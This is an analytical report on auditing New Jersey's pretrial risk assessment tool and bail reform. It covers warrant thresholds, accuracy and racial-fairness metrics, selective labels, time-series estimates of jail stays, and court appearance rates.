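In May 2017, the Attorney General lowered the police threshold for a warrant from a score of 4 to 3, but the formula for calculating scores stayed the same. An auditor comparing April's scores with June's could therefore have found the same spread across racial groups and the same accuracy in predicting missed court dates, even though a person who scored 3 had become more likely to spend a night or two in jail.

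Changing the cutoff can also create or remove a racial gap. In a hypothetical group of 100 Black and 100 white defendants, 50 people of each race score 3 or more, but 30 Black defendants and 20 white defendants score 4 or more. With the cutoff at 4, Black defendants are one and a half times as likely as white defendants to qualify for a warrant. Lowering the cutoff to 3 removes the gap by making more people of both races qualify for jail.

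An output audit can detect this if the auditor specifies that "output" includes what the guidelines advise and not just the scores. Even then, the auditor learns only how often the guidelines pointed to a warrant, and officers can depart from the guidelines. To measure the extra nights in jail, an auditor needs jail records and an estimate of how many of June's defendants would have gone home under April's rule.

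### An accurate score that nobody uses

Suppose staff calculated every PSA score correctly but sealed it in an envelope that no judge ever opened. The scores would probably do better than usual in an accuracy audit, because nobody would have acted on them and changed the outcomes they predicted. An outcome audit would show that the scores had no effect on anyone.

That second result is correct but hard to interpret, because the effect would also be zero if judges read every score, found that it matched what they already thought, and decided as they would have anyway. Training might help if judges ignore the score, but not if the score adds nothing to what they know. Auditors could distinguish the two cases by having judges record a tentative decision before seeing the score, then counting how often they change it.

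Colorado's law depends on the same distinction. It applies only if a tool's output is more than a minor factor in a decision and "affects the outcome". To know whether it does, a company has to know what it would have decided without the tool. The law doesn't require anyone to collect the data that would show this, but it lets the Attorney General write presumptions and indicators to use instead.

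New York's rule covers fewer tools. An employer who treated a hiring score as one factor among several, as New Jersey judges may treat the PSA, could argue that Local Law 144 does not apply and that the tool therefore needs no audit.

### A score that predicts the wrong thing well

The best-known example comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored in the top 3 percent qualified automatically. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care rather than illness, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

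The score predicted cost about equally well for both races. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, they had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The health system had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so their lower costs made them look healthier than they were.

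An output audit in the New York style would have flagged the algorithm as unfair to white patients, when it was actually unfair to Black patients. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the people in the study and 17.7 percent of those above the cutoff. White patients would therefore have had an impact ratio of roughly 0.65, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the Black share would have been 46.5 percent if the hospital had chosen equally sick patients regardless of race.

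A second accuracy audit exposed the problem by comparing the same scores with illness instead of cost. Auditors therefore have to state which outcome they are checking the scores against, and someone has to decide whether predicting that outcome serves the program's purpose. If the hospital had only wanted to cut spending, cost would have been a defensible target. The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mix of cost and health, and the racial gap in illness at a given score fell by 84 percent.

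The 46.5 percent is an estimate of who would have qualified under a different rule. The study did not measure whether the extra help made anyone healthier, so none of this was an outcome audit.

New Jersey's new-criminal-activity score could have a similar flaw, because it predicts new charges rather than new crimes. If police are quicker to charge Black residents than white residents for the same conduct, the score could predict charges equally well for both groups and still overstate how much crime Black defendants commit. Comparing the score with more charge data would not reveal the error, since the same police decisions would shape those data. The failure-to-appear score is less exposed, because the courts record who comes to a hearing.

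## What audits of the score itself find in New Jersey

New Jersey's court system regularly compares PSA scores with what defendants go on to do, and people with higher scores face new charges more often. Among defendants arrested in 2023 and released, 66 percent of those who scored 6 for new criminal activity faced a new charge, compared with 11 percent of those who scored 1. This is good evidence that the score ranks people in roughly the right order, but weaker evidence of how risky any group of defendants is, and it does not show whether the score works equally well for Black and white defendants.

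### How the Judiciary runs its checks

For this check, researchers go back to the records and calculate a "research PSA" for everyone charged on a summons or a warrant that year. They can't rely only on the scores judges saw, because most defendants are released on a complaint-summons, which police can issue without a score. Grant explains that using only warrant cases would have biased the comparison with 2014, since police now give many more low-risk people a summons.

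The researchers follow each released defendant until the case ends or until 31 October of the next year, whichever comes first. The follow-up can therefore last up to 22 months for someone arrested on 1 January, but only ten for someone arrested on 31 December. A new charge counts if it concerns something the person allegedly did while on release, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Report to the Governor and the Legislature* for 2019. It counts even if the court later dismisses it, unless the record disappears. The researchers also count each arrest separately, so a person arrested twice in a year can appear twice in the data, as the reconvened Joint Committee on Criminal Justice noted in 2023.

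A recalculated score may differ from the one the judge was shown. Staff wrongly gave Jonathan Mercedes a 6, but a researcher working from corrected records would have given him a lower score, and the results would not have shown the error. Recalculating scores therefore tests the formula more than it tests daily scoring by staff.

The University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York and Luminosity, VanNostrand's firm, helped with the study of 2017 arrests. The Judiciary's researchers ran the later checks, so the court system that uses the tool has done most of the auditing.

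### Results for six years of arrests

The table shows the percentage of released defendants who faced a new charge. The two score columns count any new indictable or disorderly persons charge, and the two flag columns count only violent ones.

| Year of arrest | Scored 1 | Scored 6 | No violence flag | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9.7 | 61.6 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| 2018 | 9 | 53 | 4.8 | 11.3 |
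| 2020 | 11.7 | 59.8 | 9.1 | 18.1 |
| 2021 | 11.6 | 58.2 | 8.5 | 17.1 |
| 2022 | 13.0 | 58.7 | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| 2023 | 10.9 | 66.2 | 7.7 | 20.3 |

The 2020 figures come from the New Jersey Judiciary's *Annual Report to the Governor and the Legislature* for 2021. For 2019 defendants who scored 6, that report describes the rate only as similar. The last three rows come from the Judiciary's report covering 2022 to 2024.

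In each of these years, people who scored 6 were 4.5 to 6.5 times as likely to face a new charge as people who scored 1. The violence flag separates people less well. Flagged defendants were three times as likely as others to face a new violent charge in 2017, but only about twice as likely from 2020 to 2022.

The rates are hard to compare across years. Courts fell behind during the pandemic, and the Joint Committee found that the average case took over 100 days longer. If a person has a 1 percent chance of a new charge each month, the chance of at least one is 7.7 percent over eight months and 10.5 percent over eleven, with no change in behavior. Crime also rose nationally in 2020.

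Expungement, which deletes a case from the court's records, also changed who was in the data. The Judiciary estimated that it may have removed about 18,000 arrest records from the 2020 data, leaving 82,392 defendants. Most of the missing cases were probably minor, and their loss makes the remaining defendants look riskier. But expungement can presumably also delete a new charge against a released defendant, who would then look like a success.

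### Why a wide gap is not enough

Comparing the 1s with the 6s is an easy test, since even a crude tool should tell the extremes apart. The Joint Committee's figures for 2021 show that counting a defendant's earlier arrests with charges still pending also separates high-risk from low-risk groups. Of 36,935 released defendants with no pending charges, 19.6 percent were rearrested before their cases ended or the study period ran out. Of 7,258 who already had two or more arrests with charges pending, 57 percent were rearrested, almost the same as the 58.2 percent for people who scored 6 that year. The PSA does add something at the low end, because only 11.6 percent of the people who scored 1 faced a new charge.

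The score affects decisions such as who qualifies for a warrant and how closely staff monitor someone on release, and many of these decisions concern people with middle scores. The PSA results in the annual reports give no rates for scores of 2 to 5. The reports state that the failure-to-appear scale also works, but give no rates for any of its scores.

In 2026, legislators asked the New Jersey Judiciary for the PSA's "accuracy rate". The Judiciary replied that the tool classifies risk accurately, because actual failure rates rose with the scores. A single accuracy percentage can be very misleading when the predicted event is rare.

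If 100 of 1,000 released defendants had the violence flag, then at the 2017 rates about 14 of them would face a new violent charge, as would about 43 of the other 900. Treated as a prediction of violence, the flag would be correct for the 14 flagged people who face such a charge and the 857 unflagged people who do not, making it 87 percent accurate. Predicting that nobody will face a violent charge would be 94 percent accurate but useless. The flag is still informative, because flagged defendants have about three times the risk of the others, but in this example it misses three-quarters of the people who go on to face a violent charge.

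A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who faced a new charge has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Judiciary's published PSA results do not include the AUC.

### What the violence flag means for one person

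Most flagged people who are released do not face a new violent charge. About 86 percent did not in 2017, and about 80 percent did not in 2023. "Violent" covers conduct from murder to simple assault, which is usually a disorderly persons offense in New Jersey.

The flag still matters a great deal to a defendant because it can lead to a recommendation against release. At the 2017 rates, about one in seven released people with this flag faced a new violent charge, so a judge would be wrong to read it as "this person will probably hurt someone".

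Even "one in seven" describes only the flagged people whom judges released. The people they detained could have been more dangerous, or less.

### The people missing from the results

Outcomes are missing for people who were detained, which is known as the selective-labels problem. The problem looks small across the whole system, because judges ordered detention for 6.4 percent of everyone charged in 2018, according to Grant. But the DMF recommends against release for anyone who scores 6, so more outcomes are likely to be missing at the top of the scale.

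In an example with invented numbers, judges detain 50 of the 100 people who score 6, and 30 of the 50 they release face a new charge. The audit reports a rate of 60 percent. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30 percent, if none of the detained people would have faced a charge, to 80 percent, if all of them would have. Of 100 people who score 1, judges detain 2, and 10 of the other 98 face a new charge, so the true rate for that group is between 10 and 12 percent.

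The ranking is still correct in this example, because even the lowest possible rate for the 6s is well above the highest possible rate for the 1s, but the 60 percent figure is much less reliable. If judges had detained 90 of the people who scored 6, and 6 of the 10 they released had faced a charge, the audit would still report 60 percent. But the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 96 percent, and the ranking would also be in doubt. The Judiciary's published PSA results do not include the number of people detained at each score, which one would need to know which case New Jersey is closer to.

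The reported rates are plausibly too low, because judges may detain the riskiest people. But judges also detain people because of the charge, as happened to Hassan Travis, whose scores were 1 and 1.

In the Joint Committee's data on 7,258 released people with two or more pending arrests, 60.1 percent of those who got a summons were rearrested, compared with 51.4 percent of those who got a warrant. Police are supposed to use warrants for riskier people, so we would expect the warrant group to have the higher rate. Judges may have detained the riskiest people in that group, which would remove them from the figures. Monitoring may have helped the people in the warrant group who were released, or they may have spent more of the study period in jail. The rearrest rates alone don't show which of these explanations apply.

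Grant's researchers also calculated scores for people arrested in 2014, before any New Jersey judge had a PSA. No judge could have detained those people because of their scores, so the 2014 outcome rates for each score would be a useful check, though an imperfect one because bail kept many people in jail that year. Grant's report does not include those rates.

### When police decisions shape both sides of the test

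Because the score predicts charges rather than crimes, police decisions can affect how accurate it looks. If 30 of every 100 released defendants commit a new offense in each of two neighborhoods, police might charge 20 of the 30 in one and 10 in the other. A tool that gave higher scores in the neighborhood with more charges would do well in an accuracy audit, even though defendants in both reoffended at the same rate.

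Past policing also affects the scores through criminal records. For example, a disorderly persons conviction for marijuana possession adds a point to each scale. Alexander Shalom of the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, who sat on the reconvened Joint Committee, argues in Advancing Pretrial's *Tremendous Positive Change* that the state must address its racial disparities in marijuana arrests, which are among the highest in the country. He also believes the PSA's transparency helps make systemic racism visible. A 2021 law ordered the automatic expungement of many marijuana convictions, which presumably lowered some people's scores without any change to the formula.

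### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

An accuracy audit can compare racial groups in at least two ways, and they can give opposite answers.

The first is calibration across groups, which means that people with the same score have the same rate of later events, whatever their group. If 60 percent of Black defendants who score 6 face a new charge, 60 percent of white defendants who score 6 should too.

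The other compares error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people not charged again who had high scores. The false negative rate is the share of people charged again who had low scores. A false positive may lead to a defendant being jailed needlessly, and a false negative may lead to someone else being harmed.

The next table uses a simplified tool with only two scores. Sixty percent of people with a high score face a new charge, compared with 10 percent of people with a low score. These rates are close to the real ones for scores of 6 and 1 in 2017. The groups are invented and differ in their base rate, the share of the whole group that faces a new charge.

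| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| High score, new charge | 360 | 120 |
| High score, no new charge | 240 | 80 |
| Low score, new charge | 40 | 80 |
| Low score, no new charge | 360 | 720 |
| Rate among high scorers | 60% | 60% |
| Rate among low scorers | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 240 of 600, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |
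| False negative rate | 40 of 400, or 10% | 80 of 200, or 40% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, since a high score indicates the same risk in both groups. But among people who stay out of trouble, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high score as those in group B.

If a court requires equal error rates and adjusts group B's to match group A's, it has to give high scores to 180 of the 200 people in group B who face a new charge and to 320 of the 800 who do not. Of those 500 high scorers, 36 percent face a new charge, compared with 60 percent of high scorers in group A. A judge would then need to know a defendant's group to interpret a high score.

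No cleverer tool can escape this unless it predicts perfectly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in 2017 with a short formula. Let *p* be a group's base rate and *v* the share of its high scorers who face a new charge. Then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − false negative rate)

The formula follows from counting people. Those who get a high score and go on to face a new charge make up *p* × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For each of them, there are (1 − *v*) / *v* high scorers who face no new charge. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of the group that faces no new charge, gives the false positive rate. For group A, that is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 0.4. If two groups have the same *v* and false negative rate but different *p*, their false positive rates must differ.

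Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for scores with any number of levels. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated, the average score among people who have the predicted event is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

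New Jersey's ban on discriminatory recommendations does not settle which of these standards to use, so someone has to choose if base rates differ.

### What is known about accuracy by race

The Judiciary could run these tests, since it records defendants' race and publishes the racial breakdown of summonses and warrants. But its PSA results for the six years in the table cover all defendants together. No New Jersey figures on calibration or error rates by race appear to be public.

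In 2023 the Joint Committee asked the Judiciary for more research, with New Jersey data, to make the PSA more accurate and reduce racial disparities. It suggested studying the use of age as a factor, adding data on restraining orders, and counting convictions and missed court dates only for a limited time. If very old convictions predict little, dropping them could improve accuracy and lower the scores of groups that have more of them. If they predict new charges well, the state would have to give up some accuracy to narrow the gap in scores between groups.

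The best available evidence comes from other states. In Fulton County, Georgia, higher scores were associated with more missed court dates and more rearrests. According to a summary by Advancing Pretrial, which promotes the PSA, the researchers found no evidence that the tool scored people of color higher than their outcomes warranted. This finding concerns calibration, and if rates of missed court dates and rearrest differ by race in the county, the tool's error rates probably differ as well.

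*Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* found the same general ranking as in New Jersey, and scores were still linked to outcomes after the researchers adjusted for demographics, supervision and time on release. About 8 percent of people in the lowest-risk category faced new charges, compared with about 40 percent in the highest. The tool was less accurate for violence, which fits the weaker results for New Jersey's violence flag. The 40 percent is well below the 53 to 66 percent for New Jersey defendants who scored 6. Differences in follow-up may explain some of that gap, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that a finding about race in Georgia also holds in New Jersey.

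## Release from jail and time spent there

CJR affected how soon people got out of jail far more than how many got out. According to Grant, 94 percent of people charged in New Jersey in 2014 were released at some point while their cases were open, compared with 95.6 percent in 2017. The average time to release fell by half, from 7.4 days to 3.7. An auditor who tracked only the release rate would have concluded that the reform made almost no difference.

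### What counts as released

"Release rate" can mean several things, and Grant's figures for 2018 show how far apart the answers are:

| Group | What counts as release | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone charged | Getting a summons instead of going to jail | 67% |
| Everyone charged | Release before trial, with or without a stay in jail | 93.5% |
| Defendants with a warrant | Release before trial | 80.2% |
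| Defendants with a warrant and no detention motion | A release decision within 48 hours | 99.6% |

The last figure is so high partly because it leaves out the 49 percent of warrant defendants whom prosecutors asked a judge to detain. Those defendants usually wait in jail for about a week, and if the judge denies the motion, they count as released in the second and third rows.

The first three rows don't measure how long defendants spent in jail. In the comparison with 2014, a defendant who needed two months to raise the bail money counts as released, just like one who went home the same afternoon. The release rate could therefore be 94 percent even while jails held many people who had not paid bail.

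### The courts' comparison of 2014 and 2017

Grant's researchers compared everyone who received a summons or a warrant in 2014 with those who received one in 2017. Police gave a summons to 54 percent of defendants in 2014 and 71 percent in 2017, so the people who still got warrants in 2017 were a riskier group.

Roughly half of the drop in average time to release, from 7.4 days in 2014 to 3.7 in 2017, came from the shift to summonses, and half from faster release of everyone else. The researchers counted any same-day release, including every summons, as one day. Excluding summonses, people who were released waited an average of about 16 days in 2014 and between 11 and 12 days in 2017. If police had issued summonses at the 2014 rate in 2017, and those 2017 waits had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about 5.5 days. The split is approximate because the warrant defendants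 in 2014 and 2017 were not alike.

For people with warrants, the average total time in jail before the case ended fell 40 percent, from 62.4 days to 37.2. This average includes people who were never released. Since the 2017 group was riskier, the fall for comparable defendants was probably larger.

Grant also estimates that more than 24,000 additional people would have gone to jail in 2017 if police had sought warrants as often as in 2014. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate combines the old warrant rate with the new rule that everyone with a warrant goes to jail, so it doesn't measure how many people the reform as a whole kept out of jail. Under the old system, about three in ten people with warrants never went to jail after arrest, often because they paid bail at the police station.

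By Grant's own count, 32.1 percent of all defendants went to jail on a warrant in 2014 and 31.8 percent in 2017. The second figure can't be exactly right, since only 29 percent of defendants received a warrant that year. It may include people who first got a summons and went to jail later. Either way, the figures show no sign of a large drop in the share of defendants who went to jail.

The 2014 data are also weaker than the 2017 data. Fingerprints let researchers match one person across court and jail records, but police took them from 24 percent of defendants in 2016 and 88 percent in 2017. The courts had no master table of criminal statutes until March 2016, which made charges hard to compare. Researchers also had trouble tracing older cases that prosecutors had downgraded or sent to a municipal court. For these reasons, Grant warns against reading much into small differences. The warning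 applies to the rise from 94 to 95.6 percent, but data problems are unlikely to explain why the time to release fell by half.

A more serious weakness is that comparing two single years can't show whether jail stays were already getting shorter before 2017. If they were, some of the improvement would have happened without CJR.

### Predicting 2017 from the years before it

Anderson and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which projects an existing trend forward and compares the projection with what happened. They analyzed about 1.8 million arrest events from 2009 through 2017, counting all charges police brought against one person on one date as a single event.

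The researchers calculated a monthly figure for each outcome, such as the number of arrests. They fitted a statistical model to the figures from January 2009 through June 2016 and used it to predict each month of 2017 without the reform. They left out the second half of 2016 because some counties were already piloting parts of the reform and courts were training staff. The estimated effect is the observed figure minus the predicted one. It is statistically significant if the observed figure falls outside the prediction's 95 percent confidence interval.

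For July 2017, the model predicted 17,444 arrest events, and police made 15,264. The estimated effect is therefore a drop of 2,180, or 12.5 percent of the prediction. The researchers smoothed the estimate over neighboring months, so it describes the middle of 2017 rather than one unusual month.

CJR was not designed to reduce arrests. Almost all of the drop was in disorderly persons cases, which were 26.5 percent below the prediction, and most of that was in public-order charges such as loitering and gambling. Indictable cases did not change significantly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that new paperwork and closer oversight may have discouraged minor arrests, but other causes are possible. For example, Newark had agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice to cut back on stop-and-frisk at around the same time. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed Essex County, where Newark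 is, so changes in Newark can't fully explain the drop.

The drop in arrests makes the other results harder to interpret. In July 2017, 3,573 people went to jail after arrest, close to the 3,445 that the model predicted. But the share of arrested people who went to jail was 22.8 percent, above the predicted 19.6 percent. The share rose mostly because police were making fewer arrests, such as those for loitering, in which the person would have been released without going to jail. An auditor who looked only at percentages could have wrongly concluded that arrested people were being treated more harshly.

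### Shorter stays but no fewer bookings

To avoid this problem, Anderson and colleagues based their main results on indictable cases. The table gives the share of defendants in those cases who spent time in jail after an arrest in July 2017.

| Time in jail | Predicted | Observed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 36.7% | 39.3% | +7% |
| 3 or more days | 29.9% | 25.7% | −14% |
| 10 or more days | 20.6% | 13.0% | −37% |
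| 30 or more days | 13.1% | 8.5% | −35% |

Slightly more people went to jail, but many fewer stayed 10 days or more. The increase in bookings is to be expected, since everyone with a warrant now goes to jail. A small rise in violent charges also contributed. Among nonviolent indictable cases alone, the increase disappeared, and the drop in stays of 10 days or more was larger, at 42 percent.

The smaller effect at three days is partly due to how the researchers counted days. Jail records had dates but not times, so a person who entered on Monday evening and left on Wednesday morning counts as staying three days, even though the court met the 48-hour deadline.

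The reform therefore left some defendants worse off and others better off. A defendant who could have paid $1,000 to leave the police station in 2016 might spend a night in jail in 2017. A defendant without the $1,000 might have spent a month in jail in 2016 but only one night in 2017.

### A two-thirds drop that depends on the hearing

The study's most striking difference is much larger than any in that table. The model predicted that 21.9 percent of defendants in indictable cases would not be free, and the observed share was two-thirds lower, at 7.3 percent. But the two numbers describe different stages of a case, as Anderson and colleagues disclose in a note to the table. The prediction is based on defendants' custody status at their first hearing under the old system, while the 7.3 percent is the share still in custody after the new detention hearing.

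They also compare first hearings under the old system and CJR. The share not released was 17.3 percent instead of the predicted 21.9, a fall of about one-fifth. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the old first hearing came an average of 5.7 days after booking and the new one comes after 1.2 days. Under CJR, many of the people in jail at the first hearing were waiting for a decision on a detention motion and would go home within about a week. The detention hearing, roughly eight days after booking, is closer in timing to the old first hearing than the new first hearing is.

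Counting days since arrest avoids having to choose between hearings. The share of defendants who spent 10 or more days in jail fell by 37 percent. This figure is between the other two estimates and is the best single summary of the change.

Defendants with a release status can also still be in jail. In July 2017, 8.5 percent of defendants in indictable cases stayed in jail for 30 days or more, although the study counts only 7.3 percent as detained over the first ten months of the year. Late hearings or holds from other cases might explain the difference.

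All but one of the 21 counties had a significant drop in the share of defendants still in jail after the detention hearing. Hudson County had the highest predicted share, at 31.9 percent, but its observed share was 6.5 percent. Morris County started with the lowest share and barely changed. Anderson and colleagues argue that a few large counties changing some other policy would be unlikely to produce such a broad effect. The 2009–16 trend they measured had also stayed steady through earlier policy changes. Still, their method estimates the effect of everything that changed in January 2017, not of the PSA alone.

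### The lower threshold for a warrant

In the first months of 2017, police used warrants less than the old trend predicted. In May, Attorney General Christopher Porrino lowered the minimum score for seeking a warrant from 4 to 3.

Under the PSA's points table, one pending charge gives a score of 3 for new criminal activity, and one missed court date in the past two years gives a 3 for failure to appear. Neither fact alone met the threshold in April, but lowering it by one step on the six-point scale meant that either was enough in June.

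In July, officers still used warrants in only 43.3 percent of indictable cases, below the predicted 51.3 percent. Over the rest of the year, the warrant share climbed back toward its old level. Anderson and colleagues found that the share of defendants going to jail rose significantly above the prediction in June and kept climbing through December. By the end of the year, the reduction in stays of three or more days was no longer significant, but the reductions at 10 and 30 days lasted.

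The timing fits the new threshold, but Anderson and colleagues say only that the threshold may be the cause. Around the same time, the courts added gun charges to those for which the DMF automatically recommended against release, which could have lengthened some stays. The share of indictable cases with violent charges also rose slightly in the second half of the year. Officers may also have become used to the new warrant procedure, which was slower than the phone call it replaced.

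Counties also responded very differently to the same guidelines. Over all of 2017, the share of indictable cases with a warrant was 25.5 percentage points below the prediction in Middlesex County and 5.5 points above it in Essex County, though the Essex increase was not statistically significant.

Researchers could test the threshold explanation by looking at defendants whose higher score was 3. The score rule changed for them but not for people who scored 1 or 2 or who already had a 4. If warrants rose in May mainly among these defendants, the threshold would be the likely cause, while an equal rise at every score would point to another cause. The 2019 study does not break down warrants by score.

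### Warrants and detention since 2017

The return to warrants continued for years, with the share of defendants who got one rising from 29 percent in 2017 to 44.8 percent in 2022, according to the New Jersey Judiciary. The table compares Grant's figures for 2018 with more recent ones from two sets of the Judiciary's charts, *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants*, one for 2024 and one that runs to June 2025. The last row uses the courts' revised jail counts.

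| | 2018 | 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People charged | 135,009 | 83,183 | 42,120 |
| People with a warrant | 44,383 | 37,178 | 19,463 |
| Warrant share | 32.9% | 44.7% | 46.2% |
| Detention orders | 8,669 | 7,832 | 3,880 |
| Detention rate, warrant defendants | 19.5% | 21.1% | 19.9% |
| Detention rate, everyone charged | 6.4% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Pretrial jail population at end of period | 5,201 | 6,690 | 6,661 |

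The detention rate among everyone charged rose by almost half between 2018 and 2024, even though judges issued about 10 percent fewer detention orders. The rate rose because the number of people charged on a summons fell from about 90,600 to 46,000. That drop reflects both fewer complaints and expungement. Among people charged on a warrant, the chance of detention hardly changed.

The number of warrants has also risen recently. Police and judges issued them to 13 percent more people in the first half of 2025 than in the first half of 2024. In 2026, the New Jersey Judiciary told legislators that more than 38,000 defendants had qualified for pretrial monitoring in 2025, which means they had received a warrant. The Judiciary described that number as returning to pre-pandemic levels.

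Two sources give conflicting counts of people with warrants in 2023. The courts' report on 2022 to 2024 lists 25,505, or 37 percent of defendants, which looks like a sharp break in the trend. The New Jersey Judiciary's charts show 33,059. The two sources treat expunged cases and repeat complaints differently, but neither explains a gap of more than 7,000. Using the higher count with the report's number of summonses would put the share at about 43 percent, so the 2023 dip may not be real.

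Comparisons between counties also depend on which defendants are counted. In the first half of 2025, judges detained 45 percent of defendants with warrants in Atlantic County and 17 percent in Essex County, according to the New Jersey Judiciary. But only 35 percent of defendants in Atlantic had warrants, compared with 64 percent in Essex. The gap was much smaller among all defendants, of whom judges detained 16 percent in Atlantic and 11 percent in Essex.

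### Why the jails filled up again

The pretrial jail population fell from 7,326 on 1 January 2017 to 5,163 at the end of 2019. It reached a low of 4,217 in April 2020, early in the pandemic, and rose to 7,275 in October 2022. On 30 June 2025, it was 6,661.

That latest count is 9 percent below the level on the day CJR began. The New Jersey Judiciary's chart highlights a larger decline of 27.9 percent, measured from the end of 2015, when the jails held 9,235 people awaiting trial. The population fell by 21 percent during 2016, before the new law took effect. Grant attributes this early decline to judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers reviewing jail cases to prepare for the reform. If that is right, the early decline was partly an effect of CJR but not of the PSA scores, which judges were not yet using statewide.

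The later increase came mainly from longer stays. When a jail population is steady, it equals the number of people who enter each day multiplied by their average stay in days. If everyone held pretrial were under a detention order, the average stay would have been about 220 days in 2018 and about 310 in 2024. The real averages are lower because the jails also hold people who are waiting for a hearing. Longer stays could make the jails fuller even as judges detained fewer people.

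The New Jersey Judiciary attributes long pretrial periods to the suspension of jury trials during the pandemic and a shortage of judges. The courts had 25 judicial vacancies when CJR began and 66 in January 2023. The average pretrial period was still 337 days for people arrested in 2023, and a score that helps judges decide whom to detain can't shorten the wait for a trial.

Slower cases also affect people outside jail. According to the New Jersey Judiciary, the number of defendants on pretrial monitoring rose from 18,741 in 2018 to 45,794 in January 2025. By then, each Pretrial Services staff member had an average of 115 people to monitor. Fewer people received warrants in 2024 than in 2018, so longer cases probably explain most of this increase as well.

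### Comparing jails with the 2012 count

The courts also repeat VanNostrand's one-day count each October. These counts include people serving sentences or jailed for other reasons, such as probation violations, so they are higher than the pretrial figures. The October 2022 count was 9,340.

The published totals for the 2012 jail population differ. VanNostrand's study covered 13,003 people in 19 counties. Grant's report gives the total as 12,003, which is probably a misprint, because the same sentence gives the 1,547 people with low bail as 12 percent of the total, and they would be 13 percent of 12,003. Grant also writes that the October 2018 total of 8,482 was 6,000 lower than in 2012, which implies a 2012 population of about 14,500. Grant's researchers may have added an estimate for the two counties missing from VanNostrand's study, but they do not explain the figure. The jail population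 therefore fell by about 4,500 (35 percent) using VanNostrand's total, or by 6,000 (41 percent) using the total implied by Grant's comparison.

The number of people in jail on bail of $2,500 or less fell much more clearly, from 1,547 in 2012 to 390 in October 2018. Most of the 390 were held on municipal court orders. Of the 154 with Superior Court cases, 137 had already been released once and then missed a court date. The New Jersey Judiciary counted fewer than 100 people in jail on such bail in each October from 2020 through 2024. This fall follows directly from the near-abolition of money bail and would probably have happened without a risk score.

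People with violent charges made up 35 percent of the jail population in 2012, 47 percent in 2018 and 54.5 percent in 2024. Based on VanNostrand's total, the number of people in jail with violent charges fell from about 4,600 to 4,000 between 2012 and 2018. Their share still rose because the number without violent charges fell more, from about 8,500 to 4,500.

A person with a serious charge can have low risk scores, so the high share of serious charges does not justify the New Jersey Judiciary's inference that the people in jail are those most likely to miss court or face new charges. Hassan Travis, who scored 1 and 1, would have counted toward the serious group in a one-day count. An auditor would need the risk scores of the people in jail to check the Judiciary's claim, and the October counts do not include them.

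## Court appearance and new charges after release

The bail industry predicted that defendants with no money at stake would skip court and commit more crimes. Missed court dates and new charges both rose slightly under CJR. Released defendants attended 92.7 percent of their court dates in 2014 and 89.4 percent in 2017, and the share who faced a new charge rose from 24.2 to 26.9 percent. The New Jersey Judiciary concluded that these differences were probably not meaningful, because its 2014 data were poor. The figures rule out a collapse in attendance but leave open the possibility of a modest decline.

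### Comparing 2014 with 2017

| | 2014 | 2017 | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court dates attended | 92.7% | 89.4% | −3.3 | −4% |
| Court dates missed | 7.3% | 10.6% | +3.3 | +45% |
| New indictable charge | 12.7% | 13.7% | +1.0 | +8% |
| New disorderly persons charge | 11.5% | 13.2% | +1.7 | +15% |
| Any new charge | 24.2% | 26.9% | +2.7 | +11% |

A 4 percent drop in court dates attended is also a 45 percent rise in dates missed, so the same change can sound trivial or alarming. The New Jersey Judiciary used the milder description both for attendance and for disorderly persons charges, which it wrote "increased less than 2 percent". The rate of those charges rose by 1.7 percentage points, a 15 percent increase from the 2014 rate.

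The court appearance rate is the percentage of scheduled court dates that defendants attend. If ten defendants have ten court dates each and attend 90 of the 100, the rate is 90 percent whether one person missed all ten dates or all ten people missed one. Later summaries describe the rate as a share of defendants. The New Jersey Judiciary's report on 2022 to 2024, for example, refers to "more than 90 percent of defendants showing up for court", although the share of defendants who never missed a date could be much lower.

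Missing a court date is also different from fleeing, since someone may forget a hearing or be unable to leave work, then come to the next one. The New Jersey Judiciary inferred that defendants were coming back because courts closed 78.2 percent of the 2017 cases within the study period, compared with 80.4 percent of the 2014 cases. If many more people had fled, more cases would have stayed open. This is reasonable but indirect evidence against a large increase in flight, and the share of closed cases did fall slightly. Counting how many people returned within a month of a missed date would be a better test.

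Some of the missed court dates may come from poor notice. *Judiciary Releases Annual Criminal Justice Reform Report*, a 2019 New Jersey Judiciary press release, lists as an area for improvement how the courts notify people charged with disorderly persons offenses of their court dates. Most of these defendants get a summons, and Pretrial Services does not monitor people released on a summons.

### What officials and critics concluded

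The same press release said that defendants under CJR were "no more likely to commit a new offense or fail to show up" than those released under money bail. Chance is a poor explanation for the increases, although WHYY's *N.J. officials finally release data on bail reform. Their conclusion?* reports that court officials called them statistically insignificant. With more than 120,000 released defendants in each year, random variation would rarely move the difference between two rates by even half a percentage point.

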